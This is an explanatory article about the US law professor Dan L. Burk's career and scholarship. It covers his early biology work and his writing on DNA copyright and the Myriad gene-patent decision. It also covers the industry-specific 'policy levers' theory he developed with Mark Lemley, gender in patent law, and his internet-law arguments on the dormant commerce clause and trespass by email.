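# Dan L. Burk: From Molecular Biology to Intellectual Property Law

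## Burk's career from the laboratory to UC Irvine

Dan L. Burk (1962–2024) was a US law professor who studied how the law, especially patent and copyright law, copes with new technology. He trained as a molecular biologist and then as a lawyer. From 2008 until his death he taught at the University of California, Irvine (UC Irvine), where he helped to found the law school. He and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School developed a theory of how courts can adapt one patent statute to very different industries, which is the subject of their book *The Patent Crisis and How the Courts Can Solve It* (2009). Parrish, the dean at Irvine, noted in *Foreword* (2025) that an earlier article by the pair is among the most cited in US law. Several judges drew on Burk's early articles about the internet. He later wrote about software that makes copyright decisions and about who counts as the author of an AI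 system's output. His friend and fellow law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *In Memoriam* that he thought "patent scholar" was too narrow a label for Burk and preferred "law and science" scholar.

A patent gives an inventor a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor must publish how it works. Copyright gives an author control over copying and certain other uses of an original work, such as a novel or a sound recording, that exists in a lasting form.

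The usual economic case for patents and copyrights is the same. Inventions and creative works cost a lot to produce and little to copy. A drug company may spend years finding a molecule that works, while a rival who knows the formula can pay only for manufacturing and undercut the company on price. If investors expect that, they won't pay for the search. A temporary exclusive right lets the originator recover the outlay by charging more than the normal price. Burk (2025), in *Patent Semiotics*, called this the incentive theory of patents. He also described a disclosure theory, in which the public accepts a period of higher prices in exchange for the publication of technology, much of which firms would otherwise keep secret.

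Burk grew dissatisfied with the incentive theory. Burk (2021) wrote in the *Texas Law Review Online* that "patents are misbehaving," meaning that the people who obtain patents do not behave as the theory predicts. He proposed looking at patents as a sociologist might, as devices that structure dealings between buyers and sellers, and compared their functions to familiar ones in a grocery store or a barber shop.

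### From biology to law

Burk earned a B.S. in microbiology at Brigham Young University in 1985 and an M.S. in molecular biology and biochemistry at Northwestern University in 1987. His 2019 CV lists three laboratory papers, each with him as second author. All three appeared in 1989, when he was already a law student.

One of them concerned RecA, a protein that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to repair broken DNA. RecA lines up a damaged strand with a matching intact one so that the two can exchange pieces, and Burk and his co-authors studied which biochemical steps the exchange depends on. The other two papers dealt with platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. A clot pulls itself tight as it forms, and in one paper the team examined how antibodies or short protein fragments affect that tension when they attach to a receptor on the platelets' surface. In the other they looked at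 glycation, a reaction in which sugar sticks to proteins without an enzyme.

The law school's obituary, which Parrish reprinted, traces Burk's interest in law to the first US criminal conviction based on DNA profiling, in 1987. In DNA profiling, also called DNA fingerprinting, a laboratory compares stretches of DNA that vary from person to person to see whether a crime-scene sample could have come from the suspect. The subject suited Burk, who had a new degree in molecular biology. His first article on it, "DNA Fingerprinting: Possibilities and Pitfalls of a New Technique", appeared in 1988 in *Jurimetrics*, a journal of law and science. A follow-up appeared in 1990, the year he received a J.D., the US professional law degree, from Arizona State University.

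Burk then wrote more articles on science in the courtroom, including one on genetic privacy and one on "adversary science", the problem of scientists who act like lawyers. By 1991 he was also writing about biotechnology patents. He subtitled an article that year "Fitting Innovation to the Procrustean Bed", after the bandit of Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed. He continued for decades to study the poor fit between a single patent law and many different technologies.

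### Academic posts

Burk was a teaching fellow at Stanford Law School from 1991 to 1993 and received a J.S.M., a research master's degree in law, from Stanford in 1994. He was a visiting assistant professor at George Mason University from 1993 to 1995. By his own account, he started at Seton Hall University in 1995 as an assistant professor, teaching torts and patent law alongside courses on genetics and the internet. The obituary gives his years there as 1997–1999, but those dates match only his time as associate professor. He went to the University of Minnesota as a visitor in 1999 and stayed as a professor from 2000 to 2008.

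Burk joined UC Irvine's law school in 2008, before it had any students. He was one of a small group who left posts at established schools to set it up. According to Parrish's reprinted obituary, the faculty often met every day in the early years to prepare for the first class, which entered in 2009. The University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam* credits him with a part in the school's curriculum and early leadership in intellectual property, technology and AI. He was the first at the law school to hold the title of Chancellor's Professor.

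Burk often worked abroad during his years at Irvine. In 2011 he went to the Max Planck Institute in Munich on a Fulbright scholarship, a US government award for academic exchange, to study German and EU biotechnology patents. In 2015 he gave public lectures on biotechnology and software patents at the London School of Economics, and in 2017 he went to the Oxford Internet Institute as a cybersecurity scholar on a second Fulbright. At Irvine he taught courses on AI and the law towards the end of his career, and he was still teaching patent law in the autumn of 2023.

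Colleagues also remember Burk as an informal go-between in law school hiring. When law schools had few open channels for hiring professors from one another, people who wanted to move told Burk, and schools with a vacancy asked him for names. Goldman, who credits Burk and Lemley with his own start in teaching, estimates that Burk helped with dozens or even hundreds of appointments. *Dan L. Burk, 1962 — 2024* (Saunders, 2024) quotes Lemley as saying that Burk "would not hesitate to tell you if you were wrong".

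Burk died on 4 February 2024, aged 61. UC Irvine had planned a conference on his work while he was alive, and held it five days after his death. Its three panels covered internet law, patent law, and gender in intellectual property.

### Can anyone own the copyright in a gene?

Burk's laboratory training proved useful in two of his arguments about DNA. The earlier one began while he was still a student. In 1982 Irving Kayton, a patent expert, had proposed that copyright might protect recombinant DNA, meaning DNA that scientists have cut, joined or rewritten. The idea was plausible. Biologists write a DNA sequence as a long string made up of four letters, so it looks like a text. An engineered sequence can cost a great deal to design and very little to copy, which is the economic problem that copyright exists to solve. Congress had also added computer programs to the copyright statute in 1980,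 and if instructions for a machine could be copyrighted, instructions for a cell might qualify too.

In "Copyrightability of Recombinant DNA Sequences" (1989), Burk considered whether copyright should protect engineered DNA. In the abstract, he describes copyright as a particular bundle of exclusive rights that lawmakers may extend to a new technology if doing so serves a purpose. He wanted them to base that decision on policy rather than on DNA's resemblance to software. He compared the science and business of biotechnology with those of the software industry, found them too different for the analogy to settle the question, and concluded that copyright was not the best protection for engineered DNA.

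The question of whether copyright covers DNA arose again when supporters of DNA copyright, including the law professors Christopher Holman and Andrew Torrance, applied to register an engineered sequence with the US Copyright Office, which refused. Burk (2018) defended the refusal in *DNA Copyright in the Administrative State*. His argument there rests less on policy and more on the rule that copyright protects expression, not functional things. Courts have applied this rule since 1879, when the Supreme Court ruled that copyright in a book on accounting did not cover the accounting method.

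Burk considered ways around that rule, including some he had described in 1989. One could call a DNA molecule a sculpture because it has a three-dimensional shape, or translate its letters into musical notes and call it a score. One could also ask for a new category, since the statute's list of protected works is open-ended. None of these would protect much, because an engineered gene is valuable for what it does inside a cell, and almost nothing remains for copyright to protect once everything functional is excluded. The publisher of a biology textbook that prints the sequence can register the book, but that gives no rights over the molecule. Burk pointed to the same distinction in the history of computer chips, where the Copyright Office accepted drawings of circuits but warned that registering a drawing did not cover the chip.

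The Office itself gave four grounds in a letter of February 2014:

- DNA fits none of the statute's categories, and the Office has no power to add one.
- Its staff lack the means to judge how original a sequence is.
- A sequence is a formula for a biological process, and the statute excludes processes.
- A sequence is functional, which makes it a matter for patents.

Software is the hard case for Burk's side, since programs are also functional and yet copyright covers them. Supporters of DNA copyright could also cite *Oracle v. Google*, a 2014 appeals court ruling that gave broad protection to the interfaces programs use to call one another. Burk replied that the ruling was out of step with other courts, and that in any case Congress had added software to the statute but not DNA. That should be enough for a judge or a registrar. Congress could still add DNA, however, and the policy argument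 of 1989 is more relevant to whether it should than the legal argument of 2018.

Burk's evidence on policy came mostly from software. Courts spent years deciding what copyright in a program covers, and by the mid-1990s they had largely limited it to the program's few expressive features, excluding its technical functions. In a Nautilus interview, *Copyrighting DNA Is a Bad Idea*, Burk predicted that copyright in genes would likewise be weak and troublesome for the courts. He added that copyright can last 120 years, an odd term for a technology that changes so fast. A later law review article, *Copyright Protection for Works in the Language of Life*, warns that if the law classes DNA as a kind of "work", as it did with programs, exclusive rights could spread to the functional DNA of living organisms.

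Most of the 2018 article concerns the procedural question of how far a court should defer to the Copyright Office if the applicants sued. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of the time, courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Burk thought the Office probably did not qualify for this deference but would win without it. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in June 2024, a few months after his death, but his conclusion still holds because it did not depend on the doctrine.

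### The Myriad decision

Patents are the obvious alternative to copyright for protecting genes, but in June 2013 the Supreme Court narrowed what they can cover. The company Myriad Genetics had worked out the location and sequence of two human genes. Writing for the Court in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc*, Thomas (2013) explained that mutations in these genes can greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad held patents on DNA molecules containing the genes, and the Court had to decide whether such molecules are inventions.

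The answer depended on a detail of biology. In most human genes, stretches that code for a protein alternate with stretches that do not. To use a gene, a cell copies all of it into RNA, cuts out the non-coding stretches and joins the rest into messenger RNA, which it reads to build the protein. A laboratory can therefore obtain a gene in two forms: isolated DNA, taken from the chromosome with the non-coding stretches still in it, and complementary DNA (cDNA), copied from messenger RNA and containing only the coding stretches. Both forms carry the instructions for the same protein.

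The Court held that isolated DNA is a product of nature and so not eligible for a patent, but that cDNA is eligible because it does not occur naturally. Burk (2013), in *Are Human Genes Patentable?*, called the reasoning "puzzling and contradictory". His main complaint was that the justices had used two different tests, judging isolated DNA by the information it carries and cDNA by its structure. Myriad's isolated DNA differed chemically from the gene in the body, since taking it out of the chromosome severs the bonds at its two ends, but it counted as natural because it coded for the same product. The cDNA counted as man-made because the non-coding stretches were missing. Swapping the tests would reverse both results, since the cDNA codes for the same protein as the natural gene and the isolated DNA has ends that the natural gene lacks.

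Burk also drew on chemistry to object that the letters of a DNA sequence are shorthand for a chemical structure, so it is hard to see how a court could weigh a gene's information in one half of an opinion and its structure in the other. He saw a possible loophole in the Court's remark that Myriad did not describe its molecules in terms of severed bonds. A more careful drafter might describe the cut ends and ask for the patent that Myriad lost.

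One can defend the justices by reading their test as whether the exact DNA sequence occurs in human chromosomes. Under that test, isolated DNA can't be patented and cDNA can, except where a cDNA matches the natural sequence, an exception the Court itself made. This reading accounts for every result in the case, but it doesn't explain why missing stretches should matter and cut ends should not, which was Burk's point.

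Burk thought the problem went beyond one opinion. In the lower court, three judges had each reasoned differently about isolated DNA. One found it patentable because its structure was new, another because it had new uses, and the third found it unpatentable because it was not inventive enough. Patent law already has separate requirements that an invention be new, useful and not obvious. In Burk's view, the judges borrowed from these because the "product of nature" rule has no content of its own. The Supreme Court did not supply any. It also did not explain how the rule relates to *Mayo v. Prometheus*, its 2012 decision barring patents on laws of nature, although it had earlier sent the Myriad case back for the lower court to reconsider in light of *Mayo*.

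A decade later Jacob Sherkow, a law professor at the University of Illinois, argued that the decision had only a modest effect on patents, and that other developments in science and law had largely obscured even that effect. His argument doesn't affect Burk's criticism of the decision's logic, but the uncertainty Burk complained of may have mattered less in practice than in theory.

Burk's last article, "Patent Semiotics", was also about how much can depend on the wording of a patent. The *UC Irvine Law Review* accepted it in the week he died and published it in December 2025. Burk applied semiotics, the study of signs and their meaning, to patent claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers. An inventor never has to build the invention, so courts have only a text to go on, and they read it as if each word had a plain meaning that they could find in a dictionary. He argued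 that much of the meaning comes instead from the conventions of the people who write and read patents, and that judges would interpret claims more sensibly if they recognised this.

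## The Patent Crisis and the case for fitting patents to industries

Burk's early complaint that biotechnology fitted badly into patent law grew into a general theory through his work with Mark Lemley. Their work together began with a conversation in the Cayman Islands about how differently US courts treated DNA and software patents. *Policy Levers in Patent Law* (Burk and Lemley, 2003) set out the theory for other law professors, and their 2009 book, *The Patent Crisis*, brought it to a wider audience. They argued that industries innovate too differently for one set of incentives to suit them all, but that Congress should keep a single patent statute and judges should fit it to each industry using the flexible doctrines they already have.

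The crisis in the book's title affects only part of the economy. *Courts and the Patent System* (Burk and Lemley, 2009), an extract from the book, described in effect two patent systems under one statute. Drug companies thought patents essential and wanted them stronger. Computing companies mostly saw the system as a cost, and even those with tens of thousands of patents kept them mainly to protect themselves against other patent owners.

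### Drugs, programs and microprocessors

The authors' main example compares three products, at the prices of the 2000s:

| | New drug | New application program | New generation of microprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and money | A decade or more; hundreds of millions of dollars | Often under $1 million | Years; more than $4 billion |
| Patents in one product | Usually one | Sometimes several | Hundreds or thousands |
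| Cost of legal imitation | Low | Somewhat less than writing the original | High |

The need for patents depends as much on the cost of imitation as on the cost of invention. A generic drug maker can rely on the first company's safety tests and only has to show that its version acts like the original in the body. Drugs therefore closely fit the usual economic case for patents. A chip company spends even more, but a rival must build its own factory to compete, which gives the first company some protection even without patents.

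What an owner can do with a patent depends on how many patents cover the same product. A drug patent usually covers the whole product and keeps competitors out. A microprocessor may infringe patents belonging to dozens of companies, each of which could in principle stop the others from selling. Established chip makers therefore license their patents to one another. A newcomer with no patents to trade has to pay licence fees, which a 1998 estimate cited by Burk and Lemley put at $150 million.

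Burk and Lemley thought these differences also explained why patent scholars disagreed, because each theorist had generalised from one kind of industry. Edmund Kitch's "prospect theory" of 1977 supports broad patents so that one owner can coordinate an invention's development, which suits drugs. Theories of cumulative innovation support narrower rights that leave room for improvements, which suits software, where each version builds on the last. Other scholars worried about the "anticommons", in which making a product requires permission from many owners, any of whom can hold out for more money. Burk and Lemley thought this described biotechnology, and that the "patent thicket", a mass of overlapping claims to the same technology, described microprocessors.

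The match with biotechnology is open to doubt. Burk and Lemley themselves cited an industry survey by John Walsh and colleagues, who found that companies usually got around the anticommons problem. Burk and Lemley answered that getting around a problem does not mean it never existed, and that one way companies did so was by having patents struck down in court.

### One statute with room for judgement

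Burk and Lemley warned that if Congress wrote a separate patent law for each industry, those laws could become outdated as technology changed. Their example was a similar law for computer chips, the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1984 after six years of debate. It was meant to stop companies from copying the stencils used to etch circuits. Manufacturing methods then changed, that kind of copying became impractical, and by 2003 only one reported case had interpreted the statute.

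Separate laws would also need boundaries between industries. A device that delivers a drug might count as a medical device, a pharmaceutical or biotechnology, and lawyers would argue for whichever label suited their client. Burk and Lemley worried most about lobbying. Under a shared statute, an industry that asks for a favourable change usually meets opposition from another industry that the change would hurt. A statute for drugs alone would remove much of that opposition.

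Michael Carroll, reviewing the book in Jotwell, was not ready to rule out Congress. He wanted a closer look at two laws that he considered economically more important than Burk and Lemley's examples: the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities own patents on federally funded research, and the Hatch-Waxman Act, which governs competition between original and generic drugs. His objection is fair, because although Burk and Lemley showed that drug companies had abused Hatch-Waxman by colluding with generic rivals, a law that invites abuse can still do more good than harm.

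Fitting patents to industries may also conflict with the TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and forbids discrimination between fields of technology in the grant of patents. Burk and Lemley saw this as a reason against separate statutes for each industry, but added that neither the United States nor the European Union had followed the provision faithfully. Even if governments can get away with ignoring the provision, that doesn't mean the treaty permits such statutes, and a critic could raise the same objection to judges who favour one industry. A better answer came from a WTO panel in 2000, which accepted that countries may make good-faith exceptions for problems confined to certain products.

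Burk and Lemley's alternative depends on the difference between rules and standards. A rule, such as the twenty-year patent term, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as the requirement that an invention not be obvious, leaves a judge to weigh the circumstances. They used the term "policy levers" for flexible doctrines that courts can apply differently to different industries, and they found ten already in use.

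Some of these levers, which they called "macro", openly treat industries differently. Every invention must be useful, for example, but in most fields the Patent Office requires so little usefulness that it granted a patent on a thumb-wrestling game. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1966, however, a chemist has had to show a concrete use for a new molecule. Other levers, which they called "micro", apply everywhere but affect some industries more. The ban on patenting abstract ideas goes back to Samuel Morse, who could patent his telegraph but not every use of electromagnetism to print characters at a distance. The ban now matters most in software, where a claim to an idea could cover every program that carries it out.

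### How one judgement about skill changes two requirements

Much of the book's criticism of the courts concerns the person having ordinary skill in the art (PHOSITA), an imagined ordinary practitioner of a field. Judges use the PHOSITA in two separate tests. An inventor can't patent anything that would have been obvious to the PHOSITA. The inventor must also explain the invention well enough for the PHOSITA to make and use it, and can claim no more than that explanation supports.

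If a judge decides that a field is unpredictable and its practitioners only moderately skilled, few advances will seem obvious to those practitioners, so patents become easy to get. But the practitioners also need detailed instructions, so each patent covers little beyond what the inventor spelled out. If the judge instead thinks the field is predictable and its practitioners are experts, more advances will seem obvious and fewer will earn patents. But experts need less explanation, so a short description can support a broad claim.

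Burk and Lemley found the first pattern in biotechnology and the second in software. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears nearly all US patent appeals, treated biotechnology as an uncertain art. A known method for finding a gene did not make its sequence obvious, so whoever found the sequence could patent it. But in 1997 the court held that a description of rat insulin DNA did not support a claim to the insulin DNA of other mammals. Biotechnology therefore got many narrow patents. Software got few but broad patents because the court required very little disclosure, not even source code, and would probably reject small improvements as obvious. The first person to program a function could claim the function itself, however others later programmed it.

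Burk and Lemley thought the court had these results backwards. For biotechnology, they distinguished invention from innovation, the whole process of bringing an invention to market. Laboratory tools had made finding a gene fairly routine, but turning it into an approved medicine remained slow, costly and uncertain. No one would pay for that work if a rival could avoid the patent by making a small change to the sequence. They wanted a stricter test of obviousness and a looser disclosure requirement, which would produce a few powerful patents.

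For software they wanted the reverse. Patents on small improvements would be easier to get, but would require fuller disclosure and have narrower claims. They also proposed a new lever to protect reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. Reverse engineering a program usually requires making at least a temporary copy, which may infringe a patent on the program.

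A court could get much of this by swapping its assumptions about the two fields. In biotechnology this would arguably bring the law closer to the facts, because Burk and Lemley complained that judges underestimated what biologists could do. In software it might require judges to assume that programmers are less capable than they really are. Burk and Lemley had suggested elsewhere that courts could set the level of skill separately for obviousness and for disclosure, as two questions of policy. That would give judges more control, but the PHOSITA would then be more a tool for reaching the result a judge wants than a description of real practitioners.

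### Two Supreme Court decisions

Two decisions issued between the article and the book gave judges more discretion. One of them, *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), concerned an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor. The Federal Circuit had looked for a suggestion in earlier work that would lead an engineer to combine known parts. The Supreme Court told judges to consider instead what an ordinary practitioner would know and could work out, and to credit that person with some creativity. Burk and Lemley expected more patents to survive in fields where practitioners know little and more to fail in sophisticated fields.

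*eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) dealt with injunctions, the court orders that stop an infringer from selling a product. Burk and Lemley had listed injunctions as a possible lever in 2003. The statute provides only that courts "may" grant them, but courts did so almost automatically, so the owner of a patent on one small component could threaten to take a whole phone or computer off the market and demand far more than the component was worth. In *eBay* the Supreme Court told judges to decide case by case, and they now consider whether the patent owner would suffer harm that money cannot repair, which side an injunction would affect more, and the public interest.

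Within two years, Burk and Lemley could see that patent owners who sold competing products nearly always got injunctions, while those who only licensed their patents nearly always had to accept money instead. The test doesn't mention industry, but it affects drug and computing companies differently because drug patents almost always belong to companies that sell drugs, while many of the owners who sue computing companies sell nothing.

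Later data support them. Christopher Seaman (2016) studied contested requests for permanent injunctions in the seven and a half years after *eBay*. Judges granted 16% of requests from firms whose business is enforcing patents and about 80% of requests from other patent owners.

The change may have benefited the public only slightly. In *A New Approach to Patent Reform*, Freilich, Meurer and colleagues (2024) built an economic model of the whole patent system, from the decision to invent through to litigation, and calibrated it to US experience. They estimated that *eBay* raised social welfare by only 0.1–0.2%, that the Supreme Court's 2013 limits on the terms of patent settlements raised it by 3.6%, and that more thorough examination at the Patent Office could add 3.0%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and a small total could hide larger gains and losses in particular industries.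 Still, they suggest that the lever Burk and Lemley saw emerge was not among the most valuable.

Some in Washington want to undo it. In February 2025 Senators Chris Coons and Tom Cotton reintroduced the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, under which courts would presume that a patent owner who proves infringement should get an injunction. In June the Justice Department and the Patent Office told a federal court in Texas that a patent owner who makes no product can still suffer harm that money won't repair. Since drug companies already win most of their injunctions, the change would affect computing companies most.

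### Can judges do the tailoring?

Burk and Lemley supplied some of the best evidence against their own plan, which would give the Federal Circuit more responsibility for economic policy. By their account, the court had got both biotechnology and software backwards. Most of its judges had no technical training or patent experience when they joined, and they cited less scholarship than judges on other appeals courts.

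Burk and Lemley replied that the court was already making patent policy, because any ruling on obviousness or disclosure helps some industries and hurts others. They argued that judges should take these effects into account. They preferred courts to Congress because litigants bring judges detailed evidence and life tenure makes judges harder to lobby. They also pointed to competition law, which US courts have built up from a few sentences of statute. These arguments make a good case that judges can't avoid making patent policy, but they are weaker evidence that judges would make it well. The orderly results after *eBay* are probably the best support for the second claim.

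Uncertainty is a harder objection to answer. Companies plan years ahead, and it is harder for them to predict a court's decision under a standard than under a rule. Polk Wagner, a law professor, defended the Federal Circuit's preference for rules on this ground. Burk and Lemley thought certainty did not justify badly fitted incentives. Yet when they argued against judges who decide as little as possible, they said that continuing legal uncertainty was unacceptable in innovation policy. These two views are compatible only if courts apply standards consistently enough for companies to predict the outcome.

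*Rules for Patents* (2011) challenged the idea that case-by-case litigation is the best way to make patent policy, and favoured the Patent Office instead. Burk and Lemley had accepted a supporting role for the Office, mainly in finding facts. They thought it poorly placed to do more because it decides whether to grant a patent but never sees licences or infringement disputes. They also rejected the charge of judicial activism, arguing that judges would be filling gaps left by Congress, which could overrule them.

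Congress was less helpless than *The Patent Crisis* had suggested. The America Invents Act of 2011 gave drug companies a rule they wanted, which gives priority to the first inventor to file an application. It gave computing companies new ways to challenge patents at the Patent Office. It also created a special procedure, which expired in 2020, for challenging patents on financial business methods. But Congress left injunctions to the courts and dropped its contested proposals on damages.

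The courts' record is mixed. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, and lower courts then struck down many software patents. Burk and Lemley had identified the abstract-ideas doctrine as a lever especially useful for software. But they wanted many narrow software patents, and after *Alice* inventors were more often left with no patent than with a narrow one.

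The Court moved further from Burk and Lemley's advice in biotechnology, where they had wanted looser disclosure requirements so that inventors could claim more than the exact molecules they described. Amgen had claimed a whole class of antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a particular protein, but had identified only 26 of them by their structure. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the justices unanimously held the claims invalid because the company had not taught others how to make the full range. The Court had already ruled in *Myriad* that isolated human genes cannot be patented.

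### Who is the person of ordinary skill?

Burk later asked whose habits of thought the PHOSITA represents. Tort law, which covers injuries such as those from careless driving, has a similar figure, the "reasonably prudent person", formerly the "reasonable man". Tushnet (2007), in *Virtual Women*, recorded a talk in which Burk compared the two and noted that many scholars had questioned how far the reasonable person was still a man.

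Burk (2011), in *Do Patents Have Gender?*, used "gender" to mean social roles and expectations, not biological sex. He found no rule that now keeps women from obtaining patents, although some women's inventions were once recorded under the names of their husbands, fathers or brothers. Women still received fewer patents than men. He accepted that this might reflect the smaller number of women in science and engineering, but he also suspected that the legal standards played a part. Tait (2011), in *Dan Burk Do Patents Have Gender*, traced this part of his argument to the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, who held that supposedly objective views are often male ones.

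Burk (2015), in *Diversity Levers*, gave a clearer example involving race. The Patent Office had considered BiDil, a combination of two known heart drugs, too obvious to patent. It reversed its position after the applicant reported unexpectedly good results in African-American patients and limited the claim to them. Burk drew on the legal scholar Jonathan Kahn, who observed that the results were surprising only if white patients were treated as the norm. The supposedly neutral test of obviousness therefore contained an assumption about who counts as typical.

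Burk made a similar argument about gender. He wrote that patent law assumes an analytical way of inventing, while Western societies teach many women to approach problems differently. An inventor who works by intuition may produce something just as useful but find it harder to document in the form patent law requires. In *Gendered "Objective" Patent Law*, Lai later argued more broadly that the law favours masculine ways and fields of creation despite its neutral wording.

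The gap in patenting is better documented than this explanation for it. *The Gender Gap in Academic Patenting* cites research finding that women on US university faculties patented at about 40% of the men's rate. Burk noted in his 2007 talk that women in the life sciences patent less often but that their patents receive more citations, so weaker inventions are unlikely to explain the gap. Gerhardt, in *Gendered Words and Patent Grant Rates*, reported an attempt to predict from the features of an application whether the Patent Office would grant it. The predictions were right just over 60% of the time, and writing style influenced them more than the inventor's gender did. This result fits Burk's suspicion that the form of an application matters, but it does not show that women invent differently, and a study of applications can't account for women who never apply.

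Burk proposed that courts use the non-obviousness requirement as a "diversity lever" to narrow the gender gap in patenting, much as he and Lemley had wanted courts to use it to fit patents to different industries. A court would first have to know what holds women back. If the main obstacle is that few women enter engineering, or that universities give them less help with patent applications, changing the test of obviousness may do little. Burk acknowledged that scholars still had considerable work to do in finding where such levers would be effective.

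## Internet law and copyright decisions made by software

Burk and Lemley's policy levers depend on judges who can fit an old doctrine to a new technology. Burk had already tried this for the internet. In 1996 he proposed using an old constitutional doctrine to limit state regulation of the internet, and in 2000 he criticised judges who had stretched an old tort to cover unwanted email. He later asked whether software could apply a flexible copyright doctrine in a judge's place.

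### State law on a network without borders

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this a limit on the states, called the dormant commerce clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state trade. Even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if it burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state.

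In "Federalism in Cyberspace" (1996), Burk argued that this doctrine left the states little room to regulate the internet. He restated the argument in economic terms in "How State Regulation of the Internet Violates the Commerce Clause" (1997). States compete for residents and companies, which can leave if they dislike a state's laws, and states can copy rules that have worked elsewhere. Delaware, for example, attracts a large share of US company registrations with its specialised corporate law. But this competition works only if each state's laws stay within its borders.

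Burk used New Jersey's investment law to show how one state's rules could burden online businesses in other states. Some New Jersey officials held that any offer people could read online in the state had to comply with the law, even if nobody there invested. Websites at the time could not tell where their visitors were, so a broker in another state would have to follow the strictest state's rules for everyone. If two states' rules conflicted, the broker might have to stop trading online. Moving to another state would not help, and no state could experiment with a less strict rule. Burk concluded that a state should regulate its own residents and leave the rest to Congress. Minnesota, for instance, could punish Minnesotans who gambled online.

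A federal court in New York soon reached a similar result. The state had made it a felony to send minors certain sexual material by computer. In *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (1997), the trial judge, Loretta Preska, likened the internet to a highway or railroad and blocked the law on three grounds:

- It reached conduct wholly outside New York. An artist in California who showed work online to a buyer in Oregon could face prosecution in New York.
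- Its burdens outweighed its benefits, partly because nearly half of internet communications came from abroad, where New York could do little.
- The internet needed one set of national rules, which only Congress could supply.

The obituary that Parrish reprinted describes Burk's 1996 article as the basis of Preska's decision and of a 1999 ruling against a similar New Mexico law. Preska cited the article for the small point that an internet address may not show where its user is. Burk, for example, taught in New Jersey but still used an account at a Californian university. Preska probably drew on the article for more than that, because her survey of state internet laws and some of her phrases closely match Burk's 1997 version, which came out after her ruling but presumably repeated material from 1996.

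Critics thought Preska had gone too far. Gaylord (1999), in *State Regulatory Jurisdiction and the Internet*, objected that she had stripped the states of their traditional powers over health, safety and morals. In a fuller reply published in 2001, Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes pointed out that state laws often affect people elsewhere, offline as well as online, and that courts do not strike them down for that alone. They wanted judges to compare a law's costs to outsiders with its benefits. They also expected websites to get better at locating their users.

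They were right about the technology, and websites now routinely estimate a visitor's location. Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh later argued that the validity of a state internet law should generally depend on whether sites can do this cheaply and reliably. David Post, who disagreed with them, quoted their position in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*.

The Supreme Court weakened Burk's legal argument further in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows, wherever the farm is. Producers complained that the state was regulating farms elsewhere. The Court refused to treat a law as almost automatically invalid because of its effects in other states. It reinterpreted *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), which Burk and Preska had both relied on, as a case about discrimination against out-of-state business.

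That removes most of Preska's first ground, although the Court left room to strike down laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state. Her second ground survives, but the justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits. The Court also acknowledged older rulings against neutral laws that burdened trucks and trains, so her comparison with railroads may still help a challenger.

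A pork producer can keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. Burk argued that a website could do neither. His argument is now much weaker for a large company that knows where its users are, but somewhat stronger for a small site that cannot afford to follow fifty sets of rules, or whose visitors disguise their location.

### Trespass by email

A chattel is movable property, such as a car. The car's owner can sue for trespass to chattels if someone dents it, but not if someone merely touches it. The law protects land more strongly, since a landowner can sue a person who walks across it without doing any damage.

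In the 1990s, US courts began to apply trespass to chattels to computers. They used it first against bulk email, then against companies that collected data from competitors' websites, and then against small numbers of non-commercial emails (Bellia 2004). Burk argued in "The Trouble with Trespass" (2000) that the courts were neglecting the requirement of harm. One early case, *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), concerned people who used an automatic dialling program to search for telephone access codes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in its *Amicus Curiae Letter to CA Supreme Court* that the *Thrifty-Tel* court had relied on authorities about land to drop the requirement of physical contact with the property. The letter quoted Burk's complaint that the opinion "blithely glosses over this distinction".

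In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), bulk email had used up disk space and processing power, which is arguably harm to a computer, but the court also counted the loss of customers' goodwill. Burk objected that once damage to a business counts as damage to its machines, a judge can find harm almost anywhere. One of Hamidi's lawyers recalled Burk's example in Madisonian's *Against Cyberproperty* (2008): a viewer could sue a broadcaster for sending unwelcome advertisements to a television set. Burk suggested nuisance law as a better model because it lets judges weigh an activity's harm against its usefulness.

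The lawyer's client was Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer who had sent six emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over 21 months. He broke no security measures, and he removed anyone who asked from his list. The emails did not slow Intel's computers, but employees spent time reading them and technical staff spent time trying to block them. Intel won a court order against further emails. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California reversed it by four votes to three, holding that Intel had to show that the emails had damaged its computers or interfered with how they worked.

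The majority quoted "The Trouble with Trespass" three times. It used Burk's phrase "impairment by content" for Intel's theory that a computer is harmed when people dislike a message it delivers. It also borrowed his point that employees are not chattels to answer Intel's claim for lost working time.

The obituary says the court adopted Burk's analysis, which is true of his main point about harm but not of all his criticism of earlier cases. The court left open whether lost goodwill could ever count as harm. It also accepted that a risk of future harm might be enough, as in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge, which compared prices across auction sites, visited eBay's site about 100,000 times a day. This was only 1–2% of the requests eBay received, but the trial judge feared that others would copy Bidder's Edge and overload the system.

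Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Hamidi* that the law should protect a server as it protects land, so that an owner could exclude anyone without proving harm. He expected most owners to keep their systems open because they benefit from the traffic, and the rest to negotiate terms. Janice Rogers Brown, one of the dissenting judges, compared Hamidi to someone who paints a slogan in washable paint on a rival candidate's cars. She thought the rival should be able to stop this even though the paint does no lasting damage.

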